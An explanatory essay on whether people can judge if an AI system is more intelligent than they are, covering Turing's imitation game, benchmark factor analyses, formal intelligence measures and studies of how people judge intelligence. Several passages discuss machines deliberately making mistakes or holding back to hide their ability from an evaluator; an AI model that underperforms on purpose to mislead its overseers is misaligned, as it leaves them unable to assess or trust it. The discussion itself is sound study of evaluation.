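# Can a human judge whether an AI is more intelligent than they are? Conversational tests and systems that hide their ability

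## What was Turing's test meant to show?

The Turing test, named after the British mathematician Alan Turing, is the best-known way of judging a machine by its conversation. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, one human and one machine, and then says which is the human. Turing called this the imitation game. He designed it to answer a different question from whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system is more intelligent than the person talking to it.

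People often confuse three questions about a machine: whether it is human, whether it is intelligent, and whether it is more intelligent than the person judging it. Answering one leaves the other two open. A dog is intelligent up to a point but isn't human. A four-year-old is both, but most adults can reason better than she can. A chess program on a laptop can beat nearly everyone at chess, but whether to call it intelligent is a matter of taste. The interrogator in the imitation game only has to find out which player is the machine, and someone who opens a chatbot usually knows from the start that it is one.

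Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with the question "Can machines think?" but almost immediately replaced it with the imitation game. He thought that settling the question by looking at how people ordinarily use the words would amount to an opinion poll, which he considered absurd. He seems to have treated thinking and intelligence as much the same thing; as Rapaport (2026) points out in *Has AI Succeeded?*, the words "intelligence" and "intelligent" appear in only two places in the paper apart from the title.

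### The rules and the famous forecast

Turing first describes the game without a machine. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is which. They communicate by teleprinter, a typewriter that sends its text down a wire, so that the interrogator can't hear their voices. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, for example by describing a woman's haircut when asked about his hair. The woman tries to help, and her best plan is probably to tell the truth. She can also say that she is the real woman, but this proves nothing, because the man can say the same. Both may brag about their strength or charm as much as they like, and the interrogator cannot demand a demonstration.

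Then a machine takes the man's place. Turing asks whether the interrogator will now go wrong as often as in the game between the man and the woman, and he replaces "Can machines think?" with that question. Some commentators have concluded that the machine must pretend to be a woman. The philosopher Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, thinks this unlikely, because a later passage of the same paper gives the other part to a man. On his reading, the man-woman game only supplies the score that the machine must match. If interrogators mistake the man for the woman in, say, four games out of ten, then a machine does well if they mistake it for the human equally often.

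Turing forecast that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. This was a guess about computing around the year 2000, though people often quote it as the test's pass mark. *The Turing Test*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats the percentage and the five minutes as adjustable settings that the test itself does not fix. Random guessing would be right half the time, so a machine could fulfil the forecast even if interrogators still identified it correctly more often than not.

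What the pass mark is instead remains unclear. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, records three rival ways of scoring the game: by the figures in the forecast, by whether the machine does better than chance at passing for the human, and by the comparison with the man-woman game. Turing's wording seems to favour the comparison. He set neither a length for the game nor a number of rounds. (Researchers also disagree, as Rapaport notes, on whether large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, have passed.)

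A 1952 BBC radio discussion gives another reason not to treat the forecast as the test. The mathematician Max Newman suggested that it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, and Turing agreed, estimating at least 100 years. He had earlier predicted fifty years for a five-minute test with an average interrogator. His estimate depended on how difficult the questioning was, which would make little sense if five minutes and 70% defined success. In the broadcast he also replaced the single interrogator with a jury of people who were not experts on machines, and required the machine to fool a "considerable proportion" of them. He proposed calling the machines that pass "Grade A" machines, to leave open whether they think.

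### A wrong sum

Turing wrote a few specimen questions and answers to show how widely the questioning may range. The interrogator first asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, and the witness declines, saying it never could write poetry. When asked to add 34957 and 70764, the witness pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621. The interrogator then poses a simple chess ending, king and rook against king, and after 15 seconds the witness gives the mating move.

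The correct sum is 105721. In the tens column, 5, 6 and a carried 1 make 12, so a 1 should carry into the hundreds column, where 9, 7 and 1 make 17. Forgetting that carry makes the hundreds digit 6 instead of 7 and gives 105621, which is the sort of mistake a person makes. Turing never comments on it in the paper. The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum considers an accident unlikely and takes the error for a small joke that Turing left for alert readers. This is a guess about Turing's intentions, but a later passage in the paper supports it.

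Turing is answering people who say that machines cannot make mistakes. They argue that an interrogator could unmask the machine by setting it arithmetic problems, because of its "deadly accuracy". Turing replies that a machine programmed for the game would "deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator". The half-minute pause in his sample dialogue also looks deliberate, since an electronic computer of 1950 could add two five-digit numbers in a small fraction of a second.

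He adds that a real mechanical fault in the machine would probably show in a badly chosen mistake. An answer of 12, for example, would fool nobody. To give a convincing wrong answer, the program therefore needs a fairly good model of how people go wrong at sums, as well as whatever it needs to get them right.

In the 1952 discussion, Turing allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks", including pausing before it answers and making spelling mistakes. According to Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the machine could even pose as a foreigner with a limited grasp of the local culture and vocabulary. Most of these tricks make the machine look slower or less knowledgeable than it may be.

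Turing's test is about whether a machine can think in the way people do, and it has no score above "human". This is a problem for anyone who wants to know whether a machine is more intelligent than they are. The computers of 1950 were already far better at arithmetic than any interrogator, but the rules of the game reward a machine for hiding this, since it gains nothing by being better than the human witness and loses if the difference shows. Turing assumed that the machine's best strategy was to give the answers a man would naturally give.

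Turing had considered machines more intelligent than people. In a 1951 radio talk he said that a machine that can think "might think more intelligently than we do", and that people would feel greatly humbled as a species even if they could still turn off the power. But he never adapted the imitation game to identify such a machine. This is especially clear in an earlier version of the game, from a report he wrote in 1948. A poor chess player plays against either another poor player or a "paper machine", a written set of rules that a third person carries out by hand, and tries to tell which one the opponent is. Turing said he had done an experiment like this. He did not use wins and losses to rank the players, although they are a good way to rank two chess players.

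Turing is also wary of interrogators who feel superior because they have made a machine give a wrong answer. Results in mathematical logic, most famously Gödel's theorem, imply that any particular machine of the relevant kind has questions it cannot answer correctly. An interrogator who knew how the machine worked could ask one of these questions and be sure that any definite answer was wrong. Turing accepts that the resulting feeling of superiority is genuine but advises against giving it much importance, because people also give plenty of wrong answers and because the "petty triumph" is over only one machine, when another may be cleverer than the interrogator.

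### Machines that think unlike people

Turing also draws on the arithmetic when he raises the objection that his game may be unfair to the machine. A man pretending to be a computer would do very badly, because his slow and faulty sums would give him away at once. Similarly, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. Turing calls this objection "a very strong one", but replies that it need not trouble us if someone nevertheless builds a machine that plays the game satisfactorily.

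This answer concedes that an intelligent machine could lose, and claims only that strange ways of thinking are no reason to doubt a machine that wins. Copeland, introducing Turing's paper, writes that success in the game is arguably sufficient for thinking but not necessary, just as breathing unaided is enough to show that someone is alive, although a patient on a ventilator is alive too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a machine that refuses on moral grounds to lie. It would lose as soon as the judge asked whether it was a machine, for reasons unrelated to its intelligence.

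Whether winning is sufficient is disputed. In 1956 Claude Shannon and John McCarthy pointed out that a machine could in principle win without thinking, by looking up its replies in a table that covered every course the conversation might take. For a conversation of limited length, the table would be finite but enormous. An interrogator who types 500 characters, using only the 26 letters and the space, can do so in 27<sup>500</sup> ways, which is more than 10<sup>715</sup>. The observable universe holds about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Copeland answers that the table would refute a definition of thinking, since a definition has to hold in every conceivable world, but that Turing offered only a criterion for machines that somebody could build.

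The lookup table is a weaker objection than it seems when the question is who is cleverer. Even a machine that ran on one could hold a human conversation, whether or not we would say it thinks.

### Ability, performance and bounds

"Would be able to" in that sentence refers to a system's ability, or capability, which is what it could do if it tried and had the right prompting and equipment. Its performance is what it does on a given occasion. A father who plays good chess but lets his daughter win has the ability to beat her, even though his performance in that game is a loss.

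Performance can fall short of ability by accident or on purpose, and the wrong sum could be either. Turing distinguishes "errors of functioning", in which a part breaks and the machine does not work as designed, from "errors of conclusion", in which it types something false. A deliberately wrong total is false even though every part of the machine is working properly. Turing doesn't say whether the witness in the specimen dialogue is the human or the machine, and a reader can't tell from the answer, 105621, because it could come from a person who forgot to carry a digit or a computer that had immediately found the right total.

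People can learn about a system's ability from its performance alone, but mostly in one direction. Performance can establish a lower bound, which is a level of ability that the system has at least. If a traveller swings a 20-kilogram suitcase onto a luggage rack, she can lift 20 kilograms, and possibly a good deal more. An upper bound is a level that the system does not exceed. We can be sure that a stranger on a running track won't run 100 metres in five seconds, but only because we already know what human bodies can do; watching him jog a lap wouldn't tell us that.

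The mating move in the specimen dialogue sets a modest lower bound on the witness's ability, since, barring a lucky guess, the witness can checkmate a lone king. The wrong sum and the witness's refusal to write a sonnet set no upper bound, because a machine built to pass for human would give the same answers. A few pages later, Turing imagines a machine that writes sonnets and can defend them. Asked why its first line has "a summer's day" and not "a spring day", it replies that the alternative would not scan. An interrogator who had heard only the earlier refusal could not have ruled out that this machine was the witness.

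Turing compares that exchange about the sonnet to a viva voce, an oral examination used to find out whether a candidate understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". The examiner questions one candidate, with no second witness for comparison, and Rapaport observes that language models typically face tests of this kind. A viva is also much closer than the three-player game to a person's conversation with a chatbot, except that the examiner usually knows the subject better than the candidate does.

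## What would it mean for an AI to be more intelligent than a person?

Most people would agree that an adult is more intelligent than a four-year-old, because the adult does better at nearly any mental task. The comparison is harder when each side is better at some tasks. A pocket calculator is better than its owner at long division but can do little else. Today's AI systems outperform people at far more tasks than a calculator does, but they still do worse at some that many people find easy. To judge whether such a system is more intelligent than they are, a person must first decide how much weight to give each task.

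### One scale

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He explained this by a single quantity, general intelligence or *g*. Psychologists estimate *g* as the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variance between test-takers. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that in people, *g* typically captures 40–60% of this variance.

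The scores of AI systems show a similar factor, and often a stronger one. Krakauer analysed the scores of 19 language models on five benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, and found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variance. Larger samples give lower figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts the share at 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and the research group Epoch AI found about half with a wider mix of tests in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. But Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors rather than one in a 2023 study of 29 models, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews.

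Scores rise together partly because newer models beat older ones at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time from each benchmark, the share fell from 90% to 77%, so time explains only a small part of the factor. The rest may still not reflect a single ability. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at unrelated tasks. In the "contingent" one, models have many separate abilities, and developers improve all of them because customers want them all.

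Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent world in a weak second factor. The models that scored highest on it were good at long tasks with tools but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all Anthropic's Claude models, so Epoch AI calls the factor "Claudiness". Krakauer also reports that the main factor's share fell from 92% among models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among models released from September 2024, but the later figure is based on only four models.

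Even a deep factor would not settle whether a machine is more intelligent than a person, because these studies compare models only with other models. More expensive cars tend to be both faster and quieter, and the same may be true of boats, but this doesn't help anyone rank a car against a boat. People and models also find different things hard. Most people do well on the visual puzzles in the ARC-AGI benchmark but little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many language models have shown the opposite pattern.

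IQ tests have the same problem. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) accept in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that language models can score above the human average on them. But a high score is informative about a person only because solving such puzzles may go with wider abilities in people, and we can't assume that it does in a machine.

### Every environment at once

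The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, wanted a definition that did not depend on human tests at all. They went through psychologists' definitions of intelligence and distilled them into one: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts. An environment is anything that responds to its actions with observations and a numerical reward, as a chess game might pay 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. The intelligence of an agent is then

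Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

Here π is the agent, defined as the rule by which it chooses its next action from everything that has happened so far. μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is at most 1. V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward the agent would collect in μ on average. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the sum, written Σ, of these average rewards over all environments in E, each multiplied by its weight 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>.

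An environment's weight halves with every extra bit needed to describe it, so ten more bits reduce the weight to about a thousandth. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they think intelligence includes a preference for simple explanations. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says 10. An examiner would mark 58 wrong, even though the polynomial 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 gives 2, 4, 6, 8 and 58 for k = 1 to 5.

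Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, gets a very low score because it does superbly in one environment, which has a small weight, and badly in almost all the others. Legg and Hutter write that a human should do well in very simple environments, but that it is hard to know without experiments how well one would do in complex ones. The formula therefore defines what it would mean for a machine to be more intelligent than a person, but doesn't establish whether any machine is.

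Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no method can calculate K in general. Showing that a program is the shortest one for the job requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those never finish running, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them. Legg and Hutter suggest replacing K with a measure that also counts a program's running time, which would make approximations possible.

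The weights also depend on the choice of programming language. A program that is short in one language may be long in another, so changing the language can reverse the ranking of two agents. Legg and Hutter expect this to matter little for highly intelligent machines. The mathematician Samuel Alexander also criticizes the weights in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), pointing out that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity below 100 bits, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

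The formula also measures performance rather than ability, because V counts the reward an agent actually collects. This is a difficulty for a judge who suspects that a system is holding back. Legg and Hutter seem aware of it, since they call an agent that acts at random the least intelligent, "at least among those that are not actively trying to perform badly".

### Learning from less

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* that a high score may show only skill. In Krakauer's summary of the argument, developers can produce skill with enough training data, and the system may still be unable to reason in general. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. If one person grew up speaking Finnish in Helsinki and another learnt to speak it equally well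 in six months from a grammar book, the second has shown more intelligence in Chollet's sense.

A judge who only hears an answer can't tell whether the speaker worked it out or remembered it. This is even harder to tell with a language model. Epoch AI notes that outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't tell which tasks would be unusual for it. A question that seems new to the person asking it may closely resemble many questions in the training data.

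Chollet's measure can also rank a machine as less intelligent than a person it outperforms at every task, if the machine needed a million times as much practice. That ranking would not reassure a person negotiating with the machine, because its current ability matters more to them than how the machine acquired it.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that there is a ranking of intelligence to discover. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, but they deny that anyone can list and weight all the goals and environments without being arbitrary. For any model that gave each system an exact intelligence score, there would always be another, about as plausible, that gave very different results.

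They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and subhuman at others, often within the same field. An image classifier, a program that labels pictures, might mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. No human would do this, but it doesn't prove that the program lacks general intelligence, just as falling for optical illusions doesn't prove that people lack it. The mistake might place the program well below us if all minds could be ranked on a single scale. Likewise, an excellent result on one kind of task does not show that a system is good at others.

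This last claim seems a little too strong. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that a single scale loses a lot of information only to the extent that different abilities are weakly correlated. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 AI benchmarks, so a model that ranks high on one usually ranks high on another. A brilliant result is therefore some evidence of wider ability, at least among the abilities that benchmarks test. Those abilities are not a random sample of what a mind might do, because developers know the benchmarks and work to improve their scores on them. An odd error is weaker evidence, because failing at one task doesn't change the minimum ability that the system has shown at another.

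Claude models in November 2026 are a good example of an uneven profile of abilities. On 9 November, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI system completes real freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, reports a score of 41.3% for the new model, against about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Eleven days after the release announcement, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the computer-checked proof the next day.

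So AI helped to settle a question that mathematicians had failed to answer for 167 years, while one of the best models still did worse than a freelancer on most of the jobs. But Alpöge guided the search for the proof, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The index also compares the model with whichever professional did each job, so a single person who had to do all of them might well score below 41.3%.

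Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026) mentions that some people wonder whether the proof is the beginning of superintelligence, a system that exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual domain. The proof is impressive, but it is in only one domain, mathematics.

### When the weights decide

An invented example shows how much can depend on the weights. An AI system and a person both take two tests, each marked out of 100.

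| | Mathematics | Freelance work |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 90 | 40 |
| Person | 50 | 70 |

If both tests count equally, the system wins by 65 to 60. If mathematics counts for a quarter, the person wins by 65 to 52.5. The system leads whenever mathematics counts for more than three sevenths, or about 43%, but we can't work out from the scores how much it should count.

Some organisations judge intelligence by the economic value of the work a system can do. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Part of the company's business has depended on that definition. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that in October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim to have reached AGI.

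Test marks are also hard to interpret. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that someone who scores six out of ten in a maths test is not 50% better at maths than someone who scores four. When marks from several tests are combined, stretching the scale of one test has the same effect as giving it more weight.

One might try to avoid both problems by counting wins and ignoring their size. Alexander does this by treating the comparison as an election in which each environment casts one vote for the agent that earns more reward in it. However, a plain majority vote does not always produce a ranking. If three agents rank A, B, C in one environment, B, C, A in another and C, A, B in a third, then A beats B in two of the three environments, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two.

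Other voting rules have trouble too. A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow shows that in elections with at least three candidates and a finite number of voters, any rule satisfying a few modest conditions must make one voter a dictator. Here the dictator would be a single environment that decides every comparison. Alexander shows that this would be a poor measure, at least where nothing happens at random, because for any agent, another could repeat the same actions by rote, ignoring everything around it, and earn exactly as much in that environment.

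If there are infinitely many environments, the problem can be solved with an ultrafilter, a mathematical object that specifies which sets of environments are large enough to decide an election, so that the results never contradict one another. Alexander proves that if agent A then beats B, and B beats C, A also beats C. Ultrafilters without a dictator exist, but logicians have proved that nobody can produce a concrete example. No finite set of environments can decide such an election, so a judge could run a million tests without learning which agent had won. Alexander calls his comparisons "purely theoretical". They also depend on the choice of electorate, since a different one can reverse the order of the same two agents. He takes this as a sign that there are different types of intelligence.

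All these ways of combining scores agree when one side leads on every test. Suppose the AI system in the table improves its freelance score from 40 to 75. It now leads by 40 points in mathematics and by 5 in freelance work, and any weighted average of 40 and 5 is positive. The weights no longer affect who comes out ahead, and neither do the units, because changing the units doesn't change who leads on each test. The adult is ahead of the four-year-old in roughly this way.

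No agent can be better than another at every conceivable task, because whenever two agents act differently, someone could invent an environment that rewards only what the less intelligent one did. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, accordingly requires superiority in "virtually all domains of interest", and people may disagree about which domains those are. A system that is more intelligent than a particular judge may still be far from a superintelligence, because it only has to outperform her at the tasks she would count, and she may not be especially good at most of them.

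## How well do people judge intelligence, in each other and in machines?

To judge whether a machine is more intelligent than they are, people have to estimate both the machine's intelligence and their own. Psychologists have studied how well people estimate their own intelligence and each other's, usually by comparing the estimates with intelligence test scores. People judge each other's intelligence slightly better than chance.

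### Strangers on video

The psychologist Christoph Heine and three colleagues studied what makes someone a good judge of intelligence. As Hedrih reports in *Intelligent people are better judges of the intelligence of others* (2026), they showed 198 people, most of them university students, 50 one-minute videos of strangers whose intelligence the researchers had already measured. The strangers read a weather report aloud, described something they had recently enjoyed, explained the word "symmetry" or acted out a short scene. The judges rated each stranger's intelligence on a five-point scale and also took the same three tests as the strangers.

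A judge was accurate if her ratings rose and fell with the strangers' test scores. Judges were more accurate if they were more intelligent, better at reading emotions or more satisfied with their lives. Gender, empathy, openness and social curiosity made no difference. The accurate judges relied heavily on how clearly the strangers pronounced their words, and on the content and vocabulary of what they said.

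All these effects were small. RiotIQ, in *The good judge of intelligence*, gives a correlation of about 0.21 between judges' own intelligence and their accuracy, and none above 0.23 for any other trait. A correlation of 0 means that two things are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that either can be predicted perfectly from the other. At 0.21, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen judges would be more accurate about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. (This conversion and the ones below assume that both quantities follow a bell curve.) RiotIQ concludes that "it takes one to know one", which seems too strong for such a small correlation.

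The 0.21 concerns differences between judges, so it doesn't show how accurate a typical judge is. Driebe, Sidari and colleagues (2021) measured this directly in *Intelligence can be detected but is not found attractive in videos*. They gave 88 young men a set of intelligence tests and filmed them reading difficult newspaper headlines aloud, miming a word and trying to make the experimenter laugh within 30 seconds. Sixteen women who didn't know the men watched the clips and rated their intelligence. A single woman's ratings correlated with the test results at about 0.22, so given two of the men, she would pick the more intelligent one roughly 57% of the time. The average of all sixteen women's ratings was more accurate, at 0.34 or about 61%, because some individual errors cancelled out.

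Meeting the person did not help in the same researchers' second study, in which 763 psychology students rated their partners after three-minute speed dates. The ratings' correlation with test scores was only 0.12, equivalent to picking the more intelligent of two people about 54% of the time. The comparison with the videos is a little unfair, because only about three partners' ratings were averaged for each student and intelligence was measured only by a vocabulary test. As first-years on the same course, the students were probably also closer in ability than the men in the videos.

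Knowing someone for longer may not help much either. *Twins Assessing Their Own and Parental Intelligence* cites a study in which people's ratings of their own intelligence correlated only slightly more strongly with their measured intelligence (0.32) than their acquaintances' ratings did (0.29).

People judge intelligence less accurately from photographs than from videos. In *Detection of Psychopathic Traits in Emotional Faces*, 89 people judged 30 faces, and their ratings of intelligence correlated with scores on a reasoning test at 0.13 on average. Correlations for individual judges ranged from −0.44 to 0.46, so at least one judge tended to rate lower scorers as more intelligent. People seem to be responding to looks. *Perceived Intelligence Is Associated with Measured Intelligence in Men but Not Women* reports a correlation of 0.76 between how intelligent and how attractive 80 faces seemed,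 and 0.90 for the women's faces.

### Cues that work and cues that don't

Most of the useful information about a person's intelligence is in what observers hear. Gifford and Reynolds (2001), in *The Sounds and Sights of Intelligence*, had observers judge people's intelligence from sound and picture together, sound alone, picture alone or a transcript. Observers who only listened were more accurate than those who also watched. Five cues, of which the audible ones were the most useful, together accounted for nearly half of the variation in measured intelligence, a correlation of about 0.7. A formula fitted to one group of people will predict less well in another, but people's behaviour still seems to contain a good deal of information that observers fail to use.

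Some cues to intelligence are unexpected. In *Thin slices of behavior as cues of personality and intelligence*, Borkenau, Mauer and colleagues (2004) filmed 600 people in 15 different situations and found that how they read short sentences aloud predicted their test scores particularly well. Reading aloud takes no original thought, but it presumably works as a cue because people who read a great deal and understand what they are reading tend to stress the right words.

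Observers also rely on cues that are unrelated to measured intelligence. Driebe and colleagues point out that in Gifford and Reynolds's study, fluent speakers seemed more intelligent but did not score higher. In their own experiment, women judged funnier men to be more intelligent, although the men's humour was not connected to their test scores.

People can seem more intelligent when their words are heard rather than read. In *The Sound of Intellect*, would-be employers and professional recruiters rated job candidates as more intelligent when they heard the candidates' pitches than when they read them. This was still true when an actor read out a pitch that the candidate had written. The actor's voice couldn't reveal anything about the candidate's thinking, so the evaluators were rating the candidate higher because of someone else's delivery.

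People can also produce some of these cues deliberately. *Appearing smart* (2007) describes an experiment in which some participants tried to appear intelligent during a conversation. They seemed more intelligent to judges who watched the video, but not to the person they were talking to. Looking at the other person while speaking helped, and more intelligent people tend to do this anyway. The judges were more accurate about the participants who were trying to impress than about the rest. Perhaps trying to look intelligent makes a person's actual intelligence easier to see. If so, that would not help judges assess someone who is trying to look unintelligent.

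### The flawed evaluator

Articulation and eye contact are indirect signs of intelligence. A judge could also assess the thinking itself, but then her own ability matters more. The psychologist David Dunning calls this the "flawed evaluator" problem. In *On Identifying Human Capital* (Dunning, 2015), he argues that most people who judge expertise have gaps in their own, so they fail to recognise genius in others as well as incompetence in themselves.

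Dunning argues in *Dunning Kruger Effect* that judging an answer often takes the same skill as producing it. For example, recognizing a grammatical sentence takes the same knowledge as writing one. Someone without that knowledge makes mistakes, can't recognize them, and can't tell when somebody else has done better.

Dunning and his colleague Justin Kruger tested this in 1999 with a 20-question grammar test. Some weeks after 84 students had taken it, they invited back the 17 from the bottom quarter and the 19 from the top quarter and asked each to mark five other students' papers. The top students' marks had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, compared with 0.37 for the bottom students. The top students were off by about 1.8 questions per paper and the bottom students by about 3.5. The groups were small, but the gap between them was much wider than the one between clever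 and less clever judges in Heine's study. A possible explanation is that judges need to know grammar to mark a grammar test but don't need to be especially clever to notice clear articulation.

Marking the papers also let the students compare themselves with others. Before marking, the bottom students thought they had done better than about 61% of their classmates. Afterwards they said 65%, even though they had just read several papers better than their own. The true figure was 10%. The top students raised their estimate from 70% to 80%, closer to the true figure of 89%. The bottom students' result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to discover that a machine is cleverer than they are just by reading its answers.

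In a later experiment, which Dunning describes in SmartPlanet's *Q&A*, people estimated other students' scores on a logic test. They easily spotted a student who had got four questions out of 20 right. But they thought a student with a perfect score had got only 12 or 13, and an offer of up to $50 for correct estimates didn't make them more accurate. Dunning's explanation is that when a better reasoner's answer differs from yours, you assume the other person is wrong.

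Suppose a judge got 12 of the 20 questions right and marks other people's answers correct only if they match hers. She gives a perfect paper 12, because it agrees with hers only on the questions she got right. Another student gave the same answers as she did, except that he correctly answered four of the eight questions she got wrong. He got 16 right, and she also gives him 16, because his paper matches hers on the other 16 questions. She therefore ranks him above the student who got everything right, and she would give a score of 20 only to a paper identical to her own. Real judges are surely less mechanical than this, but anyone who treats disagreement as a sign of error will tend to favor answers like their own over better ones.

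### Is it a statistical artefact?

Some researchers think the Dunning-Kruger effect, the claim that unskilled people greatly overestimate themselves, is mostly an illusion. According to Social Science Space, one team generated a random test score and a random self-assessment for each of 1,154 imaginary people and got much the same pattern.

If people's self-assessments were unrelated to their scores, every group would on average place itself at the 50th percentile. The bottom quarter's actual average is about the 12th or 13th percentile, so it would overestimate itself by nearly 40 points, and the top quarter would underestimate itself by as much. Most people also tend to think they are above average, which increases the bottom group's error and reduces the top group's. Together these effects produce the famous Dunning-Kruger graph, even if nobody is especially blind to their own incompetence.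 In real data, according to Fortune (2023), critics of the effect found that nearly 80% of unskilled students estimated their ability fairly well.

The simulation shows that the graph can't prove the effect, though the effect may still be real. When Clearer Thinking simulated people who knew their own skill exactly and took a test that measured it exactly, the pattern vanished. The pattern therefore requires some error in people's self-estimates or in the test, and the dispute is about whether unskilled people misjudge themselves more. *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (Patton and Dunning, 2026) includes Dunning's reply that there are established ways to correct for the statistical problem and that other researchers have used them.

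A newer study of chess players avoids some of the difficulty, because chess ratings are an objective record of results and the players know their own. The researchers also registered their methods in advance, according to UCLA Anderson Review. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?* reports that the players still thought they were better than their ratings, by 89 points on average. The average player therefore seems to expect an even match against an opponent rated 89 points higher, when by the standard rating formula she would score about 37% of the points.

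For judging a machine, the marking experiments matter more than the famous graph, and the criticism applies to them differently. Noisy estimates of a perfect score will be too low on average, since nobody can guess above 20. But noise alone should also make people overestimate the student with four right answers, and Dunning says they recognised that student easily. If that is right, people are better at judging those less able than themselves than those more able, which random error doesn't explain.

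### Levels above one's own

In his 2008 essay "The Level Above Mine", the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky conjectured that people may be able to tell when someone is above their own level, but can't distinguish between levels far above it. If so, a person might recognise that a good mathematician and a great one are both better than she is, but be unable to tell which is which.

Yudkowsky's idea is a conjecture, and the experiments test it only indirectly. Dunning told SmartPlanet that everyone can agree on who the poor performers are but not on who the top ones are, which is roughly what the idea predicts. But on a 20-question test, someone who barely manages a perfect score hands in the same answers as someone who found the test trivial, so even an ideal judge couldn't tell them apart.

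A better study would use judges and targets of known ability, and check whether each judge ranks people above her own level less accurately than people below it. Heine's data might be suitable, since the judges and the strangers took the same tests. Even then, the results would cover only the range of human ability, and a machine might be well outside that range.

### From ELIZA to current chatbots

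People have overestimated the intelligence of computer programs since at least the 1960s. In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a program called ELIZA, whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords in what the user typed and turned the user's words into a question without understanding them. Someone who mentioned her mother, for example, would be asked about her family. Weizenbaum later wrote that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after exchanging a few messages with it, she asked him to leave the room. The tendency to attribute a mind to a program that writes fluently is now called the ELIZA effect.

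ELIZA's users thought that it understood them, but there is no record of them thinking that it was cleverer than they were. In January 2025, Elon University in North Carolina surveyed 500 American users of language models, and 49% said that the model they used was smarter than they were, including 26% who called it "a lot smarter". This is striking because people usually rate themselves above average. Models have improved a lot since the survey, so the share may well be higher today. But the survey measured opinion, and some of those users may have meant only that the model knew more facts.

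Researchers can more easily test whether people can tell a stronger model from a weaker one. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained weaker models to imitate ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of one imitator's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. Yet the imitators hardly improved on the models they were built from in tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving. The raters had mostly judged style, which the imitators had learned to copy from ChatGPT.

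On the website Chatbot Arena, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The researchers who built the site found that these votes mostly agreed with those of experts. But when they adjusted the rankings in 2024 for the length and formatting of the answers, several small models dropped and some larger ones rose. A user may reasonably prefer a long answer with neat headings because she finds it more useful, but her preference is a poor guide to which model is more intelligent.

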